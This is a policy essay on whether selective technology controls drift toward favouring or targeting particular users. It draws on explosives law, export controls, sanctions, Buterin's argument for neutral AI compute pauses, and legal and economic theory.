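# Why targeted technology controls tend to drift toward discriminating among users

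## The question and where it comes from

A technology control is any measure an authority uses to limit who may have or use a technology, or how much of it people may use. Governments control explosives, encryption, advanced computer chips and, most recently, individual AI models. A government that wants to slow a dangerous technology can cut the supply to everyone, or it can decide which people and firms may have it. Choosing among users is the more familiar method. Its critics object that it drifts over time, meaning that officials exempt favoured users and bring disfavoured ones under the control for reasons that have little to do with the original danger.

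### Stopping everyone, or choosing

The US stock market has a control that applies to all traders alike. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent in a day before 3:25 in the afternoon, trading stops across the whole market for 15 minutes, as it did on 9 March 2020 (Fortune, 2020). A fall of 13 per cent before 3:25 brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. These "circuit breakers" date from 1988, the year after a severe crash. No official chooses whom to stop, and neither a pension fund nor an amateur with a phone can ask for an exception. The halt still affects traders unequally, since one who has to sell that afternoon loses more by waiting than one who had no plans to trade.

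Controls on explosives, by contrast, are meant to discriminate among users. In the United States nobody may receive explosives without a federal licence or permit from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF's *Questions and Answers* lists the people who cannot get one, including anyone under indictment for or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, Americans who have renounced their citizenship and, with some exceptions, foreigners. Few people would want a fugitive to be able to buy dynamite on the same terms as a quarry company, and banning sales to both would close the quarries.

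The explosives law also has exemptions, which are half of what critics of selective controls complain about. Most of the law does not apply to explosives that manufacturers make for the armed forces under military regulation, or to deliveries to federal, state and local government. The amendment history in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* shows no change to either exemption since Congress passed the law in 1970. Congress has widened others. In 1975 it raised the amount of black powder that people may have for antique guns without falling under the law from five pounds to fifty, and in 2010 it added deliveries of display fireworks to Indian tribes. Because of the government exemption, ATF explains, a state university typically needs no licence to acquire explosives. The exemption depends on who runs the university, regardless of how carefully its staff store the material.

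The law also leaves room for judgement in individual cases. A person on the forbidden list may apply to the Attorney General, who may lift the ban after finding that the applicant is unlikely to endanger public safety and that relief "is not contrary to the public interest". The safety finding at least depends on the applicant's record, but the public interest test is much looser, and two honest officials could disagree about the same file.

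### Licences, lists and intermediaries

An authority can choose among users through licences or lists. A licence permits something the law otherwise forbids, and the applicant has to persuade the authority to grant it. With a list, everyone may deal freely except the people and organisations the authority has named, and the authority has to find them.

In practice the two mix. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, keeps several lists with different effects. BIS tells exporters that they may not deal with anyone on the Denied Persons List in a way that would break the order against that person. The Unverified List is only a warning that officials could not verify a party in earlier transactions, and that the exporter should settle the doubt before going ahead. The Entity List, which BIS first published in February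 1997, combines a list with a licence requirement. It names foreign companies, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items, even where the same shipment to a neighbouring firm would need none.

Neither instrument takes many officials to run, because private firms do most of the checking. These firms, called intermediaries, carry out the control on their own customers. Explosives dealers, for example, may not knowingly supply anyone who lacks a licence or permit, must report a theft within 24 hours of discovering it, and must let ATF officers inspect their records during business hours without a warrant. Authorities like this arrangement because the dealer already knows the customers and sees every sale.

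When dealers must decide which buyers to supply, they have reason to be cautious. A dealer loses one sale by turning away a lawful buyer but may face prosecution for supplying an unlawful one. Some lawful buyers will therefore go without, and a buyer who is refused may never learn whether the government or the dealer made the decision.

Export controls, financial sanctions and internet blocking all depend on intermediaries, and all have run for long enough to supply evidence about drift.

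Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Whether a licence is needed can depend on the item, the destination, the end user and, according to the National Law Review, the brokers and shippers along the way. Controls can also apply when the item stays in the country. BIS's *About Learn & Support* describes the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". The exporter is the intermediary and has to screen its own customers.

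In financial sanctions, a government names people, companies or whole states, forbids others to do business with them, and often freezes their assets. Banks carry out the sanctions day to day by comparing customers and payments with the government's list and stopping whatever matches, including payments between two foreigners that pass through the bank.

Internet blocking begins when a court, regulator or ministry orders internet providers to stop their customers from reaching certain sites. The order goes to the provider because the site's operator may live abroad, beyond the authority's reach. Most of the provider's customers are bystanders, and many will see only a page that fails to load.

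### Buterin's claim

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued explicitly in his January 2025 essay *d/acc* that targeted controls tend to drift toward discriminating among users, and that a control on AI should therefore bind everyone. The title is short for a programme of speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this was too slow. They argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, society would also have to slow the dangerous work through regulation. The essay describes which regulation he would support if they were right.

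His first choice was legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He proposed building this ability into industrial AI chips so that it would stop all of them or none. He preferred hardware to law for such a pause because, he wrote, pauses that depend on legal force have a "much greater risk of slippery-sloping into exemptions for militaries".

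Buterin thinks that if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will most likely be responsible. He cites the record of military biosecurity over the past half-century, and he expects any government that passes a safety rule to exempt its own armed forces by default, along with the companies that work closely with them. On his premises, the exemption defeats the rule because it frees the actor he considers most dangerous. A reader who thinks the main danger comes from commercial laboratories with no military ties will find the same exemption regrettable but tolerable. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from a judgement about militaries that is unrelated to how controls drift.

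Buterin objects to export controls because they inherently rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side". He has in mind proposals like the one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who has urged the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then press China into a protocol limiting how much hardware it may run. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. Where limits are unavoidable, he would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing", though he accepts that this would take hard work on cooperation.

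The essay offers these points as a forecast, with little support. Buterin gives no example of a pause that applied to everyone at first and later gained exemptions. He also combines two different predictions. The first is that governments will exempt their militaries from the start, as Congress did explicitly and by public vote with explosives in 1970. The second is that a rule which does bind the military will gradually stop doing so. Opponents can fight an exemption in a bill before it passes, but to prevent gradual erosion they need something that still works years later, when public attention has moved on. Export controls raise another difficulty because they are designed to treat friends and adversaries differently, so favouring allies is not evidence of drift. A critic would have to show officials using them for some other purpose.

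Buterin has kept to his position. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin disagreed when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres. He argued that being able to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent would be better than a complete halt, and that limits on large sites could hurt smaller, decentralised ones.

Buterin's preference for equal limits predates his writing on AI. In a 2020 essay for Nakamoto, a website about cryptocurrency, he called a mechanism "credibly neutral" if anyone can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. He counted Ethereum's rule at the time, which paid two coins to whoever added a block of transactions to its ledger, as neutral. He did not consider it neutral to pay Bob a thousand coins for writing good code, even if Bob deserves the money. He argued that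 a rule with fifty adjustable parameters can produce almost any result its designers want, so they can hide a privilege in it. With one or two parameters, they can still favour a broad group, such as the rich, but will find it hard to favour a particular friend. Frequent changes bring the problem back, because at each revision the designers can look at who currently stands where and adjust the rule to suit.

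The same essay concedes that neutrality is never total, since even a flat reward for adding blocks favours people with cheap electricity, and that a neutral mechanism may do its job badly. Buterin rejected the view that people should leave a problem alone if they cannot solve it neutrally. He accepted imperfectly neutral arrangements in the short term, preferably with time limits so that someone has to renew them openly. By that standard a licence for explosives is easy to defend. It is harder to say which other dangerous technologies resemble explosives, where officials can identify most of the risky buyers in advance.

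### The other direction

Buterin's example concerns exemption, in which a favoured user such as the state's own military escapes a control. The wider claim also covers targeting, in which officials apply a control to disfavoured users for reasons outside its stated purpose. For example, an official might refuse an explosives permit to a quarry owner because the owner has sued the agency. If the test for a permit is broad and the file is private, the official can do this without a new law. Buterin mentions this danger only in passing, warning that some forms of liability could lead states and businesses to cooperate quietly in restricting users, as in "debanking", the closing of people's bank accounts.

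The two kinds of drift, exempting some users and targeting others, leave different evidence. An exemption for the army is often written into law, where anyone can read it, but the people it benefits have no reason to complain and the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Targeting hurts particular people, who may well go to court or to a newspaper, but from outside it looks like any other refusal, and the agency can usually offer a respectable reason. Counting scandals will therefore tend to miss exemptions, and reading statutes will tend to miss targeting. A control may also drift in one way and not the other.

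The question became pressing in 2026, when a US order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from two named AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their maker, Anthropic, switched them off for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They stayed off until the Commerce Department withdrew the restriction at the end of the month, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). By December, members of Congress had also proposed bills that would let a federal regulator block models it considers dangerous, while a rival proposal, in Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, was for a general pause on AI development.

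Whether this drift should worry people who want AI controls depends on two questions. The first is whether the drift is predictable. A few bad cases prove little, because some officials will abuse almost any power. The drift is predictable only if an observer can look at how much discretion a new control gives officials, who does the checking and how a name comes off a list, and say with some confidence how the control will develop. The second question is what can resist the drift if it is predictable, whether a device that cannot tell one user from another, or courts, deadlines and published tests that make officials answer for their choices.

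## Neutral controls, selective controls and drift defined

Some controls are more likely to drift than others, and the label "neutral" does not reliably identify which. People call a control neutral because its technology cannot single out one user, because the rule does not mention users, or because no official decides individual cases. A control can have any one of these properties without the others.

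### Three tests

The mechanism test concerns how a control takes effect. When an exchange halts trading, the halt applies to everyone, because the exchange has no separate market to keep open for a favoured fund. A permit office, however, can refuse one applicant and approve the next.

The rule test is based on a control's wording. A law against training an AI model with more than a stated amount of compute refers to a quantity, and a law against using face recognition to record workers' attendance refers to an act. The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two AI models referred to users.

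The discretion test is whether an official decides case by case, with no published criterion that settles the answer. Only judgement about persons counts. A central bank's rate-setting committee uses a great deal of judgement and may get the answer wrong, but it sets one interest rate for the whole economy.

| Control | Can the mechanism single out a user? | Does the rule refer to users? | Does an official decide case by case? |
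|---|---|---|---|
| A central bank's interest rate | No | No, only to the price of borrowing | No, a committee sets one rate for all |
| A market-wide trading halt | No | No, only to the fall in an index | No, the halt is automatic |
| A compute threshold for AI training | Yes if inspectors enforce it, no if every chip does | No, only to a quantity | Only when choosing whom to inspect or prosecute |
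| A published ban on one use | Yes, because officials must find offenders | No, only to an act | Only when choosing whom to inspect or prosecute |
| A sanctions list | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes, for each name added or removed |
| An approved-customer programme | Yes | Yes, by approved status | Yes, for each application |

The interest rate and the trading halt pass every test, while the sanctions list and the approved-customer programme fail them all. A sanctions list lets people unknown to officials trade freely, but an approved-customer programme gives them nothing until officials have reviewed an application. The US framework for AI exports of January 2025 included an approved-customer programme, with a special status for "validated end users".

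The compute threshold and the ban on one use are harder to classify. Their wording is as impersonal as the trading halt's, but somebody has to enforce them, and an inspector can visit one laboratory every month and never visit its competitor. A control is fully neutral only if officials cannot treat users differently, either under the rule or in operation, so a threshold that inspectors enforce is selective in practice even though its wording is neutral. This is why Buterin trusts hardware more than law for a pause.

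Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, draw a similar distinction within a single technology. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-proof processor that could verify how people use the chips and, if governments wished, enforce limits. One way to enforce limits is a ruleset, such as a cap on the compute that may go into one model. A ruleset "would generally be the same for everyone", so whoever writes it cannot easily exert arbitrary power over a particular actor. The alternative, which they call discretionary enforcement, lets an authority act against a specific device or owner because of conduct that the chip cannot observe. Their main example is an expiring operating licence, which the authority can decline to renew, switching off the chip.

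The argument for keeping the discretionary option is that a ruleset can refer only to what a chip can detect. When a chip searches software for security flaws, nothing it can detect shows whether the chip's owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The facts that would justify treating two users differently are often ones a chip cannot detect, so a person has to judge them.

The tests can also give different results for the same device. The third part of the same study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a region lock, under which a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is near an approved server. The servers' owner has discretion over where chips may run but cannot discriminate among devices in the same place. Petrie and colleagues add, however, that if a chip's signal identifies it, the owner can disable that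 chip by ignoring its signal. Anonymous signals would remove this power, unless the owner refused to answer unidentified chips. Location can also be a proxy for identity, since a decision about a small country with only one data centre is also a decision about the firm that runs that data centre.

### Why lawyers have wanted general rules

The argument that a rule should bind everyone or no one is much older than AI. In the 1940s New York City banned advertising on vehicles but let owners advertise their own business on vehicles they used for it. A magistrate fined the Railway Express Agency, a delivery company, for selling advertising space on its trucks to other businesses. The company argued that an advertisement distracts drivers equally no matter who owns the truck. In 1949 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ordinance. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, reasoned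 that the city might well have concluded that firms advertising their own products cause a different traffic problem. He added that a city may address part of a problem without addressing all of it.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain why the complaint deserved to be taken seriously. In his opinion, reprinted alongside Douglas's in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, he wrote that there is "no more effective practical guaranty against arbitrary and unreasonable government" than requiring officials to impose on everyone whatever they would impose on a minority. Officials who may "pick and choose only a few" escape the political retribution that would follow if the same burden fell on many people.

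Jackson's argument assumes that officials answer to the people a rule affects. They lose support when a harsh rule binds a large public, so they soften or drop it, but they can keep a harsh rule that binds only a few people because they lose almost no support. Equal application therefore provides some of the restraint that courts would otherwise have to impose. Jackson also pointed out that when a court strikes down a rule for violating due process, the conduct goes unregulated, whereas a ruling on equal protection still lets the government regulate it, provided it does so more broadly. He thought New York could lawfully have banned advertising on every vehicle.

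He still voted to let the exemption stand. He accepted that the two groups of trucks presented identical dangers, but he distinguished between acting in one's own interest and acting for hire. Even a judge committed to general rules can usually find some reason to divide people into classes. The textbook's editors ask whether the city could have banned advertising vehicles whose owners had surnames beginning with M to Z. Such a ban would be public and precise, and officials would have no discretion over who fell under it. It would still be arbitrary, so removing discretion is not enough if the rule itself sorts people by something irrelevant to the danger.

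The economist Friedrich Hayek made the broader case for general rules in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee how people will use a rule, so they can only aim to make it beneficial in most cases. Courts must apply it even where the result in a single case looks bad. He quoted the philosopher David Hume's observation that the laws of property, because they ignore character, will sometimes take possessions from a generous man who acquired them by mistake and give them to a miser. Hayek accepted such results. In his last book, in a passage quoted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2021), he wrote that the greatest freedom for all comes from "uniformly restricting the freedom of all by abstract rules" that exclude discriminatory coercion.

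He argued in *The Road to Serfdom*, his earlier book against central planning, that a planning authority cannot work this way. It has to provide for people's actual needs as they arise and choose between them, so it must judge whose needs have more merit, and no formal principle can settle that. An office that rationed scarce AI chips would likewise have to decide whose work deserved them, unless it held an auction or a lottery.

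The legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted generality among the conditions for having law at all. As Waldron (2008) summarises him in *Positivism and Legality*, requirements such as that laws be clear, general and prospective make up the "internal morality of law". In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller distinguished between requiring officials to follow rules instead of deciding each case afresh and requiring that the rules contain no proper names. He placed only the first requirement in law's internal morality and treated the second as a matter of fairness. His division matches the one between the discretion test and the rule test. A sanctions list made up entirely of names can satisfy the first requirement if officials add every name under published criteria that they apply consistently.

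Jackson's mechanism is weaker for export controls and sanctions because it depends on the people affected by a rule being able to punish the officials responsible. Foreigners cannot vote, so a government can restrict every foreign buyer equally and face little opposition at home, apart from complaints by exporters who lose sales.

### Unequal effects and tailored thresholds

Suppose an authority cuts everyone's compute by 90 per cent. A company with 100,000 chips can still use 10,000 and slows down, while a university group with ten chips can use only one and may have to stop. Nobody singled out the university, and the cut passes all three tests. It also meets Hayek's standard of equality. *Beyond Hayekian Equality* explains that he defended equality under general rules of law and conduct. Such rules produce different results for people who start with different means.

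The unequal effect does weaken the protection that Jackson had in mind. If nearly all the burden falls on people whom officials have no need to please, the general wording does not restrain those officials. A ban on a product that only one minority uses is general in form but leaves that minority without allies. It seems best to use "neutral" only for a control's design and to ask separately who bears its burden. An unequal effect becomes evidence of selection when the authority chose the rule in order to produce it.

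Motive matters even more with thresholds. Suppose one firm has trained a model with twelve units of compute, its nearest rival has used nine, and a legislature regulates every model above ten. The statute names no firm, but for now it binds only one. The legislature may have chosen ten because testers first found a dangerous ability at that level, or because the firm's chief executive had quarrelled with a minister. The text would be the same in either case, and a court as deferential as Douglas's would probably accept it.

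The threshold's history can help tell these cases apart. Drafters who chose ten honestly can justify it without mentioning the firm, and they would keep it if the two firms changed places. The rule should also apply to the rival automatically when the rival trains a model with eleven units. If officials raise the threshold to fifteen just as that happens, it was in effect a control on the first firm alone.

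However, a fixed threshold can quickly go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill that was the main American AI safety proposal of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. *d/acc* notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 joined the leading models with a training cost of about $6 million, and that developers of newer models were shifting their spending from training to running them. Officials have to revise such a threshold so that it still covers the intended models, but revising it often brings back the danger of favouritism that Buterin saw in frequent changes to any rule.

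### What drift is

Drift is the movement of a control, without a new public decision, toward users or purposes that its original justification does not cover. The original justification is the reason the authority gave publicly when it adopted the control. In a public decision, the authority announces the change, gives reasons and lets opponents contest it. Identifying drift requires comparing the control at two dates, so a single improper refusal is an error or an abuse, and becomes part of a drift only if such refusals grow more common.

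The nearest established idea to drift is function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined it in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which may differ from what it actually does. A transformative change is a change in kind and not only in amount. It is imperceptible when people do not notice it as it happens, and for that reason they can fairly contest it afterwards. Koops wrote about databases and similar systems, but most of the definition carries over to controls on who may use a technology.

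Koops also observed that creep looks like steady, linear change when it is not. Suppose a government blacklists an arms dealer, then the company that ships the weapons, then the bank that lends to the shipper, and then a newspaper the bank partly owns. No step is much longer than the one before, yet a control on weapons now covers a newspaper. *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a law professor's post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how courts can extend precedents in the same way. Legal rules are unavoidably vague at the edges, and people who would resist a large extension will tolerate a small one. Comparing the latest case with the original justification, rather than with the case just before it, makes the creep noticeable.

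*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) follows Koops in treating function creep as expansion without an explicit decision. It reserves "drift" for a directional change within an unchanged purpose, as when a welfare office still pays benefits but spends more and more of its effort on policing recipients. For controls, the definition of drift has to cover both patterns, since an export office might acquire a new purpose or might keep its purpose and shift toward new targets. The paper's method of comparing a system's profile at successive points in time is useful in either case.

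A harder objection concerns the baseline. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is their normal way of operating, and that those with power decide what counts as a system's purpose in the first place. His point holds for controls too, because governments often adopt them for several reasons and publish the most presentable one. Even so, the published justification remains the best baseline available, because the public had the chance to accept or reject it and an observer can look it up.

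Kornweitz also describes a harm that arose without any transfer of personal data. When the UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would retaliate against them. Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility that information might reach American agencies was enough to put the workers at risk.

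### Changes that are not drift

The term is pejorative, and Koops asks why scholars use such a word for gradual expansion. Some changes deserve a less negative name. The Cambridge Judge Business School reports that a study co-authored by its researcher Matthew Grimes found that "mission drift" can benefit an organisation if its managers handle it skilfully.

Justified updating keeps a control's purpose and adjusts its reach because the danger has changed. If AI developers learn to build for $6 million what used to cost $100 million, a regulator who lowers a cost threshold is still acting on the original justification. An update is justified if the reasons officials first gave, applied to today's facts, would cover the new case. Koops's remedy for creep, as Kornweitz reports it, is similar. Those responsible for a system should assess it regularly and, when its functions have changed, argue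 openly why the change fits what the system is supposed to do.

This question is less useful when the original reasons were vague. *Interest Creep* (Fox, 2014) shows how American courts allow broad state interests such as "national security" and "child protection" to expand until they cover several distinct concerns, with little scrutiny of any of them. If a control rests only on national security, officials can extend it from chips to social media and then to steel, and describe each addition as an update. Nobody can prove drift from a justification that excludes nothing, which is one reason to insist on narrow purposes when a legislature adopts the control.

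Stricter enforcement means more inspections, refusals or penalties under the same test, so an agency has not drifted merely because it doubles its inspectors and finds twice as many violations. It has drifted if the extra inspections go mainly to firms that have criticised it, because the original justification gives no reason to consider critics more dangerous.

Openly legislated expansion may be bad policy, but opponents have a chance to fight it. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2012 and 2013, its members agreed to add equipment for monitoring internet traffic to the published control lists. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) finds a clear intention to cover technology for mass surveillance, and the European Union soon adopted the change in its own regulations.

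States agreed to the control lists' wording in public, but people found out only later how much some of it covered. According to the same paper, much of the later dispute goes back to a seemingly simple change in how the lists defined software, which had far-reaching effects. Other wording alarmed security researchers because it might cover their ordinary tools. Such a control starts to drift if officials enforce it against researchers whom nobody meant to cover, without a public decision to do so.

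EURODAC is the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. *How to Do It Right* (2022), a paper on biometric border control, calls it a famous example of function creep. Its original purpose was to help apply the Dublin convention, which determines the country that must handle an asylum claim. In 2013, after public debate, the EU passed a regulation that opened the database to police. By the definition above, this was expansion, not drift. The distinction might matter little to the people whose fingerprints the database holds, since they had no vote on the change.

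A control can also discriminate among users from its first day. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) notes that surveillance sometimes spreads through function creep and is sometimes intended from the beginning. Its example is Mexico, which made biometrics mandatory in 2012. Similarly, a law that exempts the army when it passes has not drifted, because its treatment of users has not changed.

### Four ways to move

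A control can drift in its targets, its purposes, its instruments or the people who hold the power, and the signs differ.

A control's targets are the people and firms it covers or exempts. The targets change when officials start refusing customers who were not involved in the original danger, or stop checking some who were.

A control's purpose can change while its targets stay the same. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for AI agents in China, considers an authority that can trace an agent's owner in cases of serious crime. Over time, the authority might begin tracing owners over administrative infractions or civil disputes. Requiring legal approval would help only while the list of acceptable legal grounds stays short. The paper concludes that no technical protocol can solve this problem, and that institutions should make such changes detectable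 and reversible.

Instruments, the means of control, can become harsher while everything else stays the same. An official may first require reports, then require licences, and finally refuse all applications. With AI chips, the move to a harsher instrument may be a small technical step. Petrie and colleagues expect that if a chip can check a claim about its use, it can probably also enforce a rule about that use, so a system that governments build for verification could become one for prohibition.

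The holder of the power can change too. A decision may pass from a court to an agency, or from an agency to a bank or internet provider that has its own reasons for refusing people. Kornweitz gives an example from data protection. European law limits the use of personal data to specified purposes, but the broad mandates of security agencies let police obtain data from other bodies, such as immigration services. The power to act on the data then passes to the police, though the data and the people in it may be the same.

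Anyone who tracks only one of these dimensions will miss changes in the others. For example, a list can stay at ten thousand names while the legal consequences of being on it grow from extra paperwork to a total ban.

### What would count as evidence

The growth of a selective control's list proves little, though critics often point to it. If an authority adds *a* names each year and removes a share *r* of the existing names, the list stops growing when removals equal additions, at a length of *a/r*.

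A list that gains 300 names a year and loses 2 per cent of its names annually settles at 15,000. If it loses 20 per cent, it settles at 1,500, even if the same people are added for the same reasons. Starting from nothing, the two lists hold about 2,740 and 1,340 names after ten years. The first takes about 34 years to reach half its final length, so it keeps growing for decades although nobody has relaxed the standard for adding a name. A name stays on it for 50 years on average, compared with five on the other.

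Slow removal can also cause drift by neglect, when a company stays on the list long after it stopped the conduct that originally justified listing it. To show this, a researcher would have to check whether the grounds for individual entries still hold. A list of steady length may also have drifted. If an authority once added 300 arms brokers a year and now adds 150 arms brokers and 150 journalists, the change would not show in the list's length.

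A better test begins with the documents in which the authority stated the control's purpose when adopting it. The researcher then samples decisions at random from at least two periods and judges whether the original justification covers each one, ideally with the names hidden so that sympathy for a target does not affect the judgement. If 4 of 100 refusals fell outside the justification in the second year and 30 of 100 in the twelfth, with no change in law or published policy in between, that would be strong evidence of drift. If the figure was 4 in both years, the authority makes mistakes at a constant rate. The same method can detect exemptions if the researcher also samples approvals.

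Officials seldom publish enough to allow this, especially when they cite security, so most discussion relies on notorious cases. *Creep and normalisation*, an article on the extraordinary criminal justice powers that followed the attacks of September 2001, says that the study of how such powers spread into unintended areas is underdeveloped.

Relying on notorious cases makes drift look more common than it is. Suppose a country has 100 selective controls and 10 of them drift. Journalists and scholars write about 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the 90 that don't drift, because stable controls attract less interest. Readers of this literature will see drift in 8 of 10 cases, when the true rate is 1 in 10.

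The distortion also affects conclusions about causes. If all ten drifting controls gave officials wide discretion, and so did 70 of the 90 quiet ones, then seven in eight controls with wide discretion did not drift. An observer who predicted drift from discretion alone would usually be wrong. Someone who studied only the drifting controls could not see this and might treat discretion as a warning sign.

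Notorious cases can still show that drift is possible and how it works from one decision to the next. To learn how often it happens, a researcher needs a sample chosen before anyone knows the outcomes, such as every licensing law a legislature passed in a given decade. The American explosives law of 1970, whose exemptions for the armed forces and government have not changed, would belong in such a sample, but laws that change so little rarely get their own study.

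## The argument that selective controls drift, and the case for selection

Without a fair sample of past controls, anyone who expects drift has to argue from the incentives of the officials, firms and lobbyists involved. Buterin gives only an outline of that argument, but economists and lawyers have worked out most of its parts. It has five premises:

1. A control that lets officials name users makes it cheap to punish or favour one of them.
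2. People who gain from an exemption, or from a rival's exclusion, lobby harder than the people who lose by it.
3. Security criteria rest on judgements and secrets that outsiders cannot check.
4. Each extension is a small step from the last, and officials seldom undo one.
5. The private firms that carry out a control refuse more people than the order requires.

Critics conclude that a selective control will tend to move toward users and purposes outside its original justification. They need not claim that it always will. Rizzo and Whitman write in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) that one step tends to lead to another, meaning only that the first makes the second more likely. Someone could accept all five premises and still expect just one selective control in ten to drift.

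### One opponent among a thousand

Justice Jackson argued that officials meet less resistance when they burden only a few people. Suppose an official wants to punish one opponent among the 1,000 users of some technology. Success would be worth 5 units of political advantage, but the official would lose 1 unit to complaints, lawsuits and lost support for each user the control affects. A neutral control would affect all 1,000 users, so the official would lose 1,000 units to gain 5. A selective control would affect only the opponent, leaving the official 4 units ahead.

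Favours work the same way. Suppose a friend would repay the official 5 for relief from a control. If the control is neutral, the official can release the friend only by giving up the control for everyone. If it is selective, the official can approve the friend's application alone, and the other 999 users may never hear of it.

If the opponent is the largest user, a size threshold can again affect that user alone. An opponent who ranks fortieth in size is safer, because a limit low enough to reach it affects 40 users, and the official benefits on balance only if the rule affects four or fewer. But a drafter can avoid this problem by adding conditions about location, age, ownership and so on. If each condition excludes about half of the users still covered, ten conditions reduce 1,000 users to about one, since two to the tenth power is 1,024. Buterin distrusts rules with many adjustable parameters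 for much the same reason.

The weak point in the example is the assumption that the official loses only 1 by abusing the power. An official who singles out an opponent risks a scandal as well as the opponent's anger, and other users may fear that they will be next. Suppose the official would lose another 50 if the abuse were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected loss rises from 1 to 6, which is more than the abuse is worth to the official. The official breaks even at 8 per cent. So abusing a power to name users carries a small expected loss only where the abuse is hard to discover. A critic can reply that abuse of security controls often is hard to discover, but that claim needs its own support.

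### Who bothers to lobby

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organise more easily than large ones. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including members who did nothing to help. Members of a large group are therefore tempted to leave the work to others, whereas one member of a small group may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves, and that regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit.

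Suppose officials put a foreign supplier on a list, and its domestic rival can then charge a million customers an extra £2 a year each. The rival can spend some of that £2 million a year on lobbyists to keep the foreign firm listed. No customer will write to a legislator over £2, and most will never connect the price rise with the list.

However, lobbyists also shape general rules. Stigler's own evidence includes the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, and so did states where the railways' average haul was long, so trucks threatened them less. A weight limit doesn't single out any group of users, yet its level seems to have followed the strength of the interests on each side. If lobbying corrupts neutral and selective controls alike, it is no reason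 to prefer neutral ones.

Critics can use Olson's theory to answer this. A railway that lobbies for a low weight limit also helps every other railway, so each would like the others to pay for the lobbying, whereas a firm that lobbies for its own exemption keeps the entire gain. Selective controls therefore remove the main obstacle to lobbying, because the interested group can be a single firm.

Lobbying can also loosen a selective control. Exporters who would lose sales are few and well organised, and a firm that officials have put on a list has as much at stake as the rival that wanted it there. The premise therefore supports the narrower forecast that controls will move toward whatever organised users want. Small firms and foreigners without local allies are most at risk.

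Olson's reasoning also weakens the invented example. If a neutral control burdens each of the 1,000 users only slightly, they may hardly resist. If each user's resistance is 0.004, the total is 4, and the official can gain by inconveniencing everyone to hurt the one opponent who suffers badly. A neutral control restrains officials only when ordinary users feel it enough to object. A 90 per cent cut in compute would meet that condition, but a modest fee probably would not.

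### Reasons that outsiders cannot check

Governments often justify selective controls on national security grounds and keep the evidence secret. This has been a problem for the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members generally promise not to discriminate among one another but may act to protect their essential security interests. Pinchis-Paulsen (2022), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, finds that the secrecy of these claims hinders both the notices members are supposed to give of their trade restrictions and other members' reviews.

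What counts as security also changes. The United States has described climate change as a security issue. In 2019, India withdrew the ordinary tariff treatment it gave to Pakistan's goods. Pakistan denied India the same treatment and banned exports to it, apart from therapeutic drugs. Yet Pakistan said it had "never statedly denied" the treatment, and cited national security. Another member would struggle to tell from that answer what Pakistan's policy was, let alone whether the threat justified it.

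Pinchis-Paulsen warns that if members do not discuss such measures openly, the WTO will "institutionally drift", meaning that trade will shift tacitly toward the terms of a few powerful members without any formal change to the rules. This resembles drift in a control, but she predicts it and does not measure it.

A secret decision need not be arbitrary, and outsiders can sometimes check part of it. Invoices can show that a company shipped parts to a weapons programme, and a judge with security clearance can read a secret file. When Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade, a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could examine whether an emergency in international relations existed. The panel gave Russia wide latitude to decide what its security required, and Russia won.

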